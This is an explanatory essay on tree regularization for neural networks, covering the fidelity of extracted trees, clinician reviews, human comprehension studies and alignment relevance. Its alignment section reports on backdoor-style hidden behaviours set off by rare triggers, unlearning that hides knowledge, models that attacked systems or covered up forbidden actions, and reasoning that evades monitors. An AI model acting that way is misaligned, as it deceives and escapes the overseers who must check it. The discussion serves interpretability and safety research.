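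Agreement on every possible input would remove the problem. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that achieve this for ensembles of decision trees, although even checking whether one tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard. They also suggest requiring exact agreement only in plausible regions of the input space. Exact agreement is impossible for most neural networks, because no finite tree with axis-aligned tests can reproduce a slanted boundary.

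A more practical option is to refit the tree. Its labels come from the network, so a hospital can fit a new tree to data from its recent patients without waiting for their outcomes. The hospital can also track how often the tree and the network disagree, and treat a rise as a sign that the patient population has changed.

However, a steady disagreement rate would not show that the network is still accurate. In Eshbaugh's housing data, the linear model matched the network as well for the highest 10% of incomes as it did in the familiar range, with an R² of about 0.65. But the network's typical error rose from 0.52 in the familiar range to 0.93 for those incomes, where the linear model, previously clearly worse than the network, predicted better.

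## Whether people can understand the extracted trees

A tree that matches its network perfectly is still useless to a doctor who can't follow it. Wu and colleagues chose average path length (APL) to measure how much work a reader has to do, but they never tested it on readers. Their only evidence about people is comments from individual doctors.

### Comments from clinicians

For the sepsis task, Wu and colleagues consulted one clinical expert, who said the trees helped him understand what the network might be doing and decide whether to trust it. The ventilation tree seemed sensible to him because it tests oxygen, carbon dioxide and breathing rate, which all measure how well a patient is breathing. The tree for death in hospital puzzled him because it predicted death for some young patients without organ failure and survival for others with organ failure. This led to hypotheses about variables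 missing from the data.

The printed tree suggests a simpler explanation. The table shows three of its leaves. Urea nitrogen is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and a low platelet count can be another sign of organ failure.

| Patients | Printed answer | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 64 or under, urea nitrogen at most 28, platelets above 102 | Dies | 27,606 |
| Aged 64 or under, urea nitrogen above 50 | Survives | 5,385 |
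| Over 64, urea nitrogen above 24 | Survives | 31,835 |

This is roughly the reverse of what a doctor would expect, and the other three printed trees have the same problem. According to their labels, the network predicts death within 90 days for 94% of inputs and predicts "on" for the maximum vasopressor dose in 98%. The ventilation tree predicts "off" for every patient with reduced consciousness and "on" for most alert patients getting little extra oxygen, while one of the regional trees does the opposite.

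Swapping the "on" and "off" labels would make the direction of all four trees medically sensible. Some numbers would be implausible, though, because the network would then predict death in hospital for 65% of inputs but death within 90 days for only 6%. Still, a labelling error seems a more likely explanation than missing variables.

If the expert saw these labels, he was right that something was wrong with the mortality tree, which is a good reason to show doctors a tree. But he approved the ventilation tree, whose printed answers also look backwards. He reportedly approved it because it used the right measurements, which a doctor can judge from a list of features without working through any predictions.

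The HIV review has a similar weakness. Clinicians confirmed that a patient's initial viral load and number of earlier treatments help predict whether the patient will take the drugs as directed. But two leaves in the printed tree have opposite labels even though the network mostly gave the same answer at both, and none of the reported comments are about this.

Wu and colleagues gave nine of the regional trees to an intensive care specialist, who found that the regions matched the way he already grouped patients. He confirmed that level of consciousness should matter for ventilation and asked whether oxygen could appear higher in the tree. He noticed that the sedation and ventilation trees were similar, and suggested defining new regions by ventilation status as well as organ failure. His reported comments don't mention the odd rule that predicts ventilation at almost exactly 40% oxygen.

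An HIV specialist could work through the mortality trees. He noted that they contain more drugs for patients with weaker immune systems, which he would expect because those patients need more aggressive treatment. The three printed trees fit this observation, testing one, two and three past drugs.

These reviews show that a specialist can read such trees and have useful ideas about them, but not how often doctors would read a tree correctly or whether they would do better with a tree than with a list of important features. To find out, researchers could ask a group of doctors to predict the network's answers for new patients, with and without the tree. They could also deliberately swap the labels in some trees and count how many doctors notice.

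### How large a readable tree can be

In their first paper, Wu and colleagues described trees with path lengths of up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand. In 2021 they were stricter, writing that a person may be able to simulate a tree with an APL of up to 10, but that beyond 20 this would be "extremely costly, if not impossible". These judgments conflict for trees with an APL between 20 and 25, and neither paper reports an experiment that would resolve the conflict.

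The sepsis networks meet the stricter standard, since some are accurate at APLs of 10 or less. The speech network does not, because it lost too much accuracy once its APL fell below about 30.

Even a tree with an APL of 10 can be too large for a reader to understand in full, since it has 1,024 leaves if every input takes ten tests.

The limits look different if the published values are average leaf numbers, as the printed trees suggest. In a balanced tree, an average leaf number of 8.5 corresponds to three tests per input, and an average of 17 corresponds to four. An "APL" of 10 would then mean three or four tests, which almost anyone could follow.

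### How well people follow trees in experiments

The largest of these experiments is by Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network by hand. The data had two to five features and were artificial, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. After computing a model's yes-or-no answer for one input, participants said what the answer would be if one feature changed slightly.

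| Model | Correct answer | Correct "what if" answer | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The trees were clearly the easiest to understand. Participants did no better than chance on the "what if" question for the network, and some needed more than 30 minutes to work through it.

But 77% is not very high when guessing gives 50%. If everybody either knew the answer or guessed, only about 54% knew it. The participants were members of the public with no special training, so doctors might do better. On the other hand, the participants had nothing else to do, while a doctor in intensive care has other patients waiting.

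A tree may not be the best way to present the same rules. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared trees with written rules and with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the answer for each. Business students who had not used any of these formats before classified examples, checked statements about a model and decided whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, which they also preferred. A hospital could turn a small extracted tree into a table without changing its answers.

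How well people understand a tree also depends on their background. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes an experiment in which 231 people predicted the decisions of a computer-controlled agent. Overall, people predicted better with a tree than with a text description, but those with little computing experience did better with the text. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to the public, one participant found a tree with just two features "more like a program". Another wanted to see only their own position on the tree, so that they could follow the branch that applied to them.

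In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people used a decision tree faster than a simplified neural network and rated the tree easier to use and interpret. When they saw the full network after the experiment, they consistently said they would have given up if asked to use it.

### Path length or total size

Tree regularization penalizes path length because Wu and colleagues assumed that it determines how hard a tree is to use. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) provide the most direct support for this assumption in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They asked 69 people, including novices and experts in data analysis, 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. They varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each test, and the depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer the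 question. This depth, which ranged from one to seven, mattered most.

Slack and colleagues found much the same. They counted the operations a computer performs to run each model, and people took longer and made more mistakes as that count rose. In their example, a path with 5 tests takes 17 operations and one with 10 takes 32, so the count for trees is three per test plus two. The experiment didn't vary the total size of the tree separately, so it can't show that size is unimportant.

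Results from the laboratory of Doshi-Velez, who co-invented tree regularization, are less favourable to path length. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) used people's response times to guide a search through 500 accurate trees for each dataset. The search led to a tree with few nodes and short paths for mushroom data, but to one with few features for census data. The researchers also showed by simulation that the best tree by one measure can rank poorly by another, so penalizing the wrong measure may produce a tree that people find hard to use.

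This is weak evidence, because only seven to nine machine learning researchers took part in each search and the differences between trees were not statistically significant. A pilot study with online workers compared two trees. The 33 people who used a tree with a medium APL took 31.6 seconds per question on average, and the 24 who used one with a high APL took 30.9. With so few people and such varied response times, the pilot could easily have missed a real difference.

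The same laboratory then tested a different format, the decision set, which is a list of separate if-then rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) noted that it was unclear whether trees should have fewer nodes or shorter paths. They recruited 900 people to answer questions about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and weren't obviously distracted.

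Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds to the response time, or about a second per line. Each new concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

Questions about changed inputs were harder. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to predict the model's answer, and got them wrong more often. Wu and colleagues particularly wanted doctors to be able to ask what would happen if a lab value changed, so APL may underestimate the effort that task takes.

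Path length seems to be a reasonable measure of the work a person does to follow one prediction, but none of these experiments tested the proposed limits of 10, 20 or 25 tests per path.

Following a tree is also different from understanding it. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), the instructions told participants to answer from the structure of the model and ignore whether it reflected reality. This makes the answers easy to score, but a doctor who reviews a sepsis tree has to ask whether each rule makes medical sense.

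### Trees that read images

A short path helps only if the reader understands each test on it. The medical trees mostly test quantities that doctors use every day, such as age and blood pressure. Some of the HIV trees test for particular mutations of the virus, which a specialist would recognize but most other doctors wouldn't. The speech trees test 26 numbers that summarize the frequencies in a sound. Hardly anyone could say what it means for one of these numbers to be below a threshold, so a speech tree with only three tests would still be hard to understand.

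Images have the same problem, because people can learn almost nothing about what a picture shows from a test on the brightness of a single pixel. Wu and colleagues tried to solve this on two standard collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). The target network took the pixels as input as usual, but the tree used the average brightness of boxes of pixels.

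They resized each image to 32 by 32 pixels and divided it into grids of 2 by 2, 4 by 4, 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 boxes. Averaging the brightness in each box gives 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 numbers per image. A tree might test whether the average brightness of the upper right quarter is below 0.3. The path-length penalty then worked as before, with a tree that had to match the network's answers using only these averages.

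Without a penalty, the network was more than 10% more accurate than the directly trained trees on both collections. L1 and L2 penalties had little effect until they reached a certain strength, and then the network gave the same answer for every image. Tree regularization produced a range of networks between these extremes. At low to medium APLs they were more accurate than the alternatives, especially on FashionMNIST, and under a strong penalty they were about as accurate as the directly trained trees.

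Both collections have ten classes of about the same size. A tree needs at least 3.4 tests per image on average to separate ten equally common classes, so a tree with a lower APL cannot separate all ten.

To show what the trees had learned, Wu and colleagues marked the boxes that each tree used on the images. Stronger penalties left fewer boxes. Many of them lay on prominent curves or parts of a garment. Others lay on blank areas, which can also be informative. For example, a 7 has empty space where a 9 has a closed loop.

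The pictures look sensible, but they show only which parts of an image the tree tests, not the thresholds or the order of the tests, so a person can't use them to work out the tree's answer. Wu and colleagues criticized lists of important features for this same reason. They also report no fidelity for the image networks and no test of whether people could follow the trees.

An average also discards most of what a person sees. In a box of 8 by 8 pixels, a white stroke two pixels wide gives an average brightness of 25% whether it is vertical or horizontal. A tree that uses smaller boxes can distinguish the two, but small boxes are nearly as meaningless as single pixels.

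Wu and colleagues doubt that simple boxes would be enough for richer collections such as ImageNet, which contains photographs of many kinds of objects. The digits in MNIST are centred, about the same size and on a plain background, so the upper right quarter covers roughly the same part of the digit in every image. In a photograph, a dog can be anywhere, at any size and in any light. Wu and colleagues suggest computing several features per box, using a trained network to find interesting regions, or dividing the image along the outlines of objects.

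### Learned concepts as inputs

A more ambitious solution is to let the tree test concepts that people already use. A network could estimate whether a photograph contains wheels, wings or windows, and a tree could use those estimates to tell a car from an aeroplane. Anyone could then understand each test, and the paths might be short.

The concepts also need checking. Suppose the network meant to detect wheels has learned to detect roads, because most wheels in its training images were on roads. The tree would then take the "wheels" branch for an image of an empty street. Its final answers could still match the main network's on nearly every test image, and fidelity would not reveal the mistake because it compares only those answers. A reader would follow each step correctly but misunderstand what the system had detected.

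Errors also add up along a path. If three concept detectors are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right for only 73% of images. In *MYOPIA* (2026), AI models that handle both images and text answered the tests in four image trees. They were right 82% of the time on tests that split the classes evenly and 88% of the time on lopsided ones. By the same calculation, at 85% per test, a path with three tests would be entirely correct only 61% of the time. People might make fewer mistakes, but they too would sometimes disagree about what a picture shows.

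Researchers could check a concept detector by comparing its output with people's labels for a sample of images. The sample should include unusual cases, such as wheels without roads and roads without wheels, because a detector that has learned the wrong concept can still do very well on ordinary photographs.

New concepts also take effort to read. In the experiments with decision sets, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rule itself spelled out the conditions. Familiar words such as "wheels" probably need less explanation than the invented concepts in that study. But a learned concept that no ordinary word describes could make the tree harder to understand even if it made the tree shorter.

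## Whether tree regularization helps with AI alignment

AI alignment needs evidence about how a capable system will behave in situations that nobody has tested. Tree regularization provides very little such evidence, because an extracted tree only summarizes the answers a network gave on a particular set of inputs. The broader idea of training networks to be easier to inspect has more promise, and researchers have since tried it on small language models.

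### What alignment asks of interpretability

In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020), the alignment researcher Daniel Filan wrote that developers should be able to find out, before they deploy a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He assumed that tests in simulated situations would not be enough. Nobody can simulate everything the head of Amazon might have to deal with, for example, and a capable system may change the situations it ends up in.

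One of Filan's examples is RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody knew when he wrote. Since no training example could contain those factors, a system could in principle behave well throughout training and act differently once it saw them. Stephen Casper similarly said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that passing a test set doesn't show that a network is doing what people want, and that interpretability tools could in theory find dangerous behaviour on very unusual inputs. One example is a Trojan, a hidden behaviour that only a specific trigger sets off.

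If a system fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of including a failure. An extracted tree can miss such rare failures too. Suppose two networks are identical except that one has a Trojan whose trigger never appears in the reference data. Both have the same tree and the same APL, so the penalty can't steer training towards the safe one.

### Barnett's two kinds of simulatability

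Matthew Barnett considered tree regularization's relevance to alignment in his 2019 post *One way to think about ML transparency*. He thought Lipton's definition of simulatability would limit interpretable models to human level or below, since anybody could match such a model by following its steps.

His example was Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move in a game by simulating many possible continuations and checking which moves tend to win. The "tree" here is the branching set of possible games, not a decision tree. A person could learn the method in an afternoon. But choosing one move by hand could mean simulating 10,000 games of 40 moves each, which would take more than three weeks without a break at five seconds per simulated move.

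Barnett therefore separated two properties:

- **Decision simulatability:** a person can step through what the algorithm does on any input and arrive at the same output.
- **Theory simulatability:** a person can study the algorithm for a few hours and then operate it with only a pen and blank paper, even if this takes a very long time.

Monte Carlo tree search has theory simulatability, but a large network doesn't, because nobody can memorize its weights, and without them a person wouldn't know how to reproduce its answers.

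One reader disputed the claim about human level, arguing that training might discover a very simple rule that nobody had thought of, which people could then follow to do better than before. The corrected Pong tree from the VIPER experiments is a modest example.

Another commenter thought that the real distinction was compressibility, meaning whether the algorithm has a short description. The discussion arrived at a measure called Kt complexity, which combines the length of a program p with the time t that it needs to produce the object x:

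$$Kt(x) = \min_p \big(\text{length}(p) + \log t\big)$$

If the logarithm is to base 2, doubling the running time adds only 1 to the complexity, the same as adding one bit to the program's length. A short but slow program such as Monte Carlo tree search therefore has low complexity.

This measure has a loophole, which came up in a separate comment. Anyone with the training data can describe a network briefly by giving the code that trained it. Even a training run of 10²⁴ operations would add only about 80 to the measure. Barnett replied that such a description makes the training procedure transparent, but people need to understand the resulting model.

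### His verdict and the objections

Tree regularization offers an approximate form of decision simulatability by Barnett's standard. He thought this was useful today for people who want reasons for individual predictions. For the long run, he cared less about why a system made one decision than about whether it was running "any bad cognitive policies", and he concluded that alignment needs something more powerful and more general.

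Barnett still wanted to keep the idea of penalizing models that are hard to inspect. He saw it as a possible middle way between two options. Developers could use only algorithms they already understand, but this would limit what their systems can do. Or they could try to extract a readable algorithm from a finished network, which he expected to be really hard.

The commenter who asked about the cases where the tree and the network disagree also asked whether 85–90% agreement might be good enough for safety. Barnett answered that he wasn't endorsing tree regularization as a safety strategy. He hoped the penalty would make the network itself easier to inspect, so people might not need the tree. The commenter then asked what would happen if something went wrong in one of the cases where the two disagree, and Barnett said he had no good response on hand.

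Another objection was that large trees are opaque too. The commenter couldn't operate one from memory after studying it, and expected any reasonably accurate tree for a task like image classification to be large, with or without the penalty. Barnett agreed that large trees are opaque. He said the hope was to find a penalty that combines a network's performance with an understandable interpretation, and conceded that tree regularization does not achieve this.

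These replies are candid, but they leave the main assumption untested. Barnett's hope requires that a network with a small extracted tree also has internals that are easier to understand, but the penalty depends only on the network's outputs.

### Filan's mechanistic transparency

Filan had already proposed the difficult option in Barnett's post, extracting a readable algorithm, in *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). He wanted tools that turn a network into something like pseudocode, an informal program that developers can read without running the system. The pseudocode may contain large steps such as "detect cats", as long as further pseudocode explains each of them, down to pieces that a person could understand with pen and paper within an hour. Combining the pieces should give the original network, or one so similar that the differences don't matter.

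An extracted tree falls well short of this. Its tests don't correspond to particular parts of the network, and replacing the network with it would change roughly one answer in ten.

Even so, Filan mentioned tree regularization as a hopeful sign in *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*. He wanted training to favour transparent networks with little or no loss of performance, and the method seemed to show that this was possible. He also wanted people to examine systems with trusted algorithms rather than another opaque network. Tree regularization partly meets this condition, because CART produces the final tree and the opaque estimator only guides training.

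A commenter who replied at length to Filan's post was more sceptical and thought that tree regularization worked only on simple tasks. On the speech data, the network had an AUC of about 0.95 and the decision tree about 0.75. (This was probably a small tree, since the large one in Wu and colleagues' table has an AUC of 0.867.) Filan had also cited the fact that many models perform about equally well (the Rashomon effect) as a sign that some are interpretable. The commenter compared this to arguing that some professional basketball players must be short because there are so many of them.

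The critic also doubted that mechanistic transparency was affordable. Researchers had spent years on a single image classifier, so human effort already made up over 99% of the cost of a classifier understood in this way. Even if the effort grew only in proportion to network size, an understood system might cost 100 times as much as an opaque one. Filan answered that nobody really knew how hard the problem was, because few people had tried to solve it, and that some people should try.

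### Obstacles in large models

The most obvious obstacle to using tree regularization itself on a modern language model is the estimator, which takes every weight in the target network as an input. One of Wu and colleagues' setups uses 1,000 weight vectors per refresh. For a language model with a billion weights, at two bytes each, those vectors would fill two terabytes. Finding their true APLs with 100,000 reference inputs would mean running the model 100 million times per refresh. Researchers could avoid this with an explicit penalty such as L1-orthogonal regularization, or apply the tree penalty to only a small part of the model.

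They would still need inputs that a tree can sensibly test. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). With 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50 million possible tests of the form "is token 412 the word *not*?" Adding one word at the start of the text also shifts the position of every token after it. As with photographs, the tree would need learned concepts, such as whether the text asks for medical advice.

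The output is also a problem, because a language model writes text rather than giving a single yes or no. Researchers could choose a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model refuses a request, and extract a tree that predicts the answer. That tree might be a useful summary of when the model refuses. But they would need a new tree for every behaviour, and they can only choose behaviours they have already thought of.

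Even a good tree would describe the model's outputs, not the computation behind them. This matters for "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that hides a fact may give the same wrong answers on a test as a model that has lost it. A tree fitted to those answers couldn't distinguish the two models, but Shone and Dunlap found signs of the difference in individual neurons.

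Finally, the failures that matter most for alignment may be very rare. Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 decisions, one of which is seriously harmful. At a typical fidelity of 89%, the tree disagrees with the agent on about 1,100 of them. If the harmful decision is among these, checking only the disagreements saves almost nine-tenths of the work. But the tree may also agree with the harmful decision. If the agent approves one fraudulent payment among thousands of legitimate ones, a tree that approves nearly all payments will approve that one too.

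### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also apply Barnett's broader idea without decision trees, by penalizing or constraining a network's internal connections directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, their program kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They didn't need an estimator network, because a program can count the nonzero weights.

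To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected parts of the model that can do the task when every other part is frozen at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

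One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, then carries the type of mark to the end of the quoted text.

A second circuit gives stronger evidence of understanding, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict mistakes. The model must close a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and a high average counts as a nested list. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 80 tokens they give only 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 from one bracket among 20 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat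 one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list.

The researchers looked inside a model and correctly predicted how it would fail on new inputs. This is much closer to what alignment needs than a fidelity score on familiar data.

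Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. By comparison, tree regularization nearly doubled training time, which Barnett considered a crucial flaw. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems. They chose three seemingly simple circuits to study by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

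OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and says that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted. In a comment on Gao's forum announcement (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

Gao and colleagues suggest a use that takes less compute. They trained a sparse model along with "bridges" that translate between its internal activity and that of an existing ordinary model at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Like an extracted tree, the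 sparse model is a simpler stand-in for a network, but it is trained to match the network's internal activity as well as its answers. Researchers might train such a model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as those involving deception.

### When the measure improves and understanding doesn't

Training for interpretability requires a number to optimize, and that number can improve without people understanding the model any better. Among ordinary networks, those with small trees or circuits may well be easier to understand. Selecting for small size can weaken this connection, because it favors any change that reduces size, whether or not the model becomes clearer. Similarly, a writer can improve a readability score based on words per sentence by chopping up sentences at random.

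The best evidence of this risk comes from *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits for tasks such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. But the method for finding circuits also succeeded on a nonsense task, in which the right word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes was over 95% accurate on this task, while the real pronoun task needed about ten. Some parts also functioned differently in the circuit than in the complete model.

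Another experiment tested whether the circuits predict behaviour on new inputs. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the gender of the first name. In the data used to find the circuits, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could use the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works for two men or two women. The full model gave the right word an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule. The replication ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit that was accurate enough on the original data. Many of those circuits gave the right word almost no probability when the genders matched.

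A researcher who trusted such a circuit would predict that the model fails in cases where it succeeds. Friedman and colleagues found the same kind of error with simplified models of bracket matching.

The replication's author says the choice of method may have contributed. Gao and colleagues froze the unused parts of a model at their average values, while the author set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. The author later thought average values might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for matching "he" or "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. The results therefore don't show that Gao and colleagues' own circuits are wrong. The author also blames the search for circuits, not sparse training. One commenter suggested removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of the unused parts, so that a circuit can't succeed merely because the errors from removing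 everything else cancel out.

Tree regularization is less exposed to this problem, because CART fits the tree to the network's answers and the penalty can fall only if those answers change. But the answers may become simpler only on the reference inputs, so it is sensible to keep one measure, such as fidelity on data from another hospital, out of training and use it only to check the result.

### Does a penalty lead to simpler computation?

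A defender of Barnett's idea could accept these risks and still expect a penalty to help on average. The bracket circuit supports this for sparse training, because it led to correct predictions about the complete model. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) goes further, using an automated pipeline built on language models to interpret individual weights across all the training data instead of one task at a time.

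Wu and colleagues did not examine whether their tree regularization penalty simplified the networks' internal computation. Researchers could test this by training networks of equal accuracy with and without the penalty and comparing the size of their circuits. They would also need to check that the circuits behave like the complete networks on new inputs.

Special training for interpretability may also be less necessary than it once seemed. Shone and Dunlap report that individual neurons in ordinary language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. If ordinary models are this easy to interpret, it is harder to justify a method that makes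 them require 100 times as much compute.

### The move away from complete explanations

Two leading interpretability teams have given up complete understanding as their main near-term goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had aimed to break networks down into understandable components and explain how these work together, but it now gives priority to research that can help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months.

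Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, although the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main defence. The team also investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and what the model was "thinking" at the time often matters in these cases.

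Another reason for the change is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Safety teams now accept incomplete explanations if they give useful warnings, so they would not reject a decision tree just because it only approximates the network. But they increasingly want tools that read a model's internal activity, and an extracted tree is fitted only to the model's outputs.

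### Small systems with meaningful inputs

Tree regularization could still help with some AI safety systems, namely small decision systems that take a few meaningful numbers as input. For example, a company might use an alarm that decides when to stop an AI agent and call a person, based on a suspicion score, the number of files the agent has opened and the amount of money involved. Staff could read a tree for this alarm and notice, for instance, that it ignores small payments however many there are. The tree would not explain why the agent behaved as it did.

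For such tasks, Rudin's advice to look for a readable model first makes sense. Even the critic of Filan's post, who was sceptical about large networks, agreed with this advice for tasks with few inputs. *How transparency changed over time* describes a 2018 challenge on predicting credit risk, in which a successful entry used a simple two-layer additive model with competitive accuracy. An additive model scores each input separately and adds up the scores, so a person can check how much each input contributed.

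A tree-regularized network is worth trying if it clearly outperforms the best readable model, perhaps because it uses a long history of events. The company should then have someone review a sample of cases where the network and the tree disagree and a sample where they agree.
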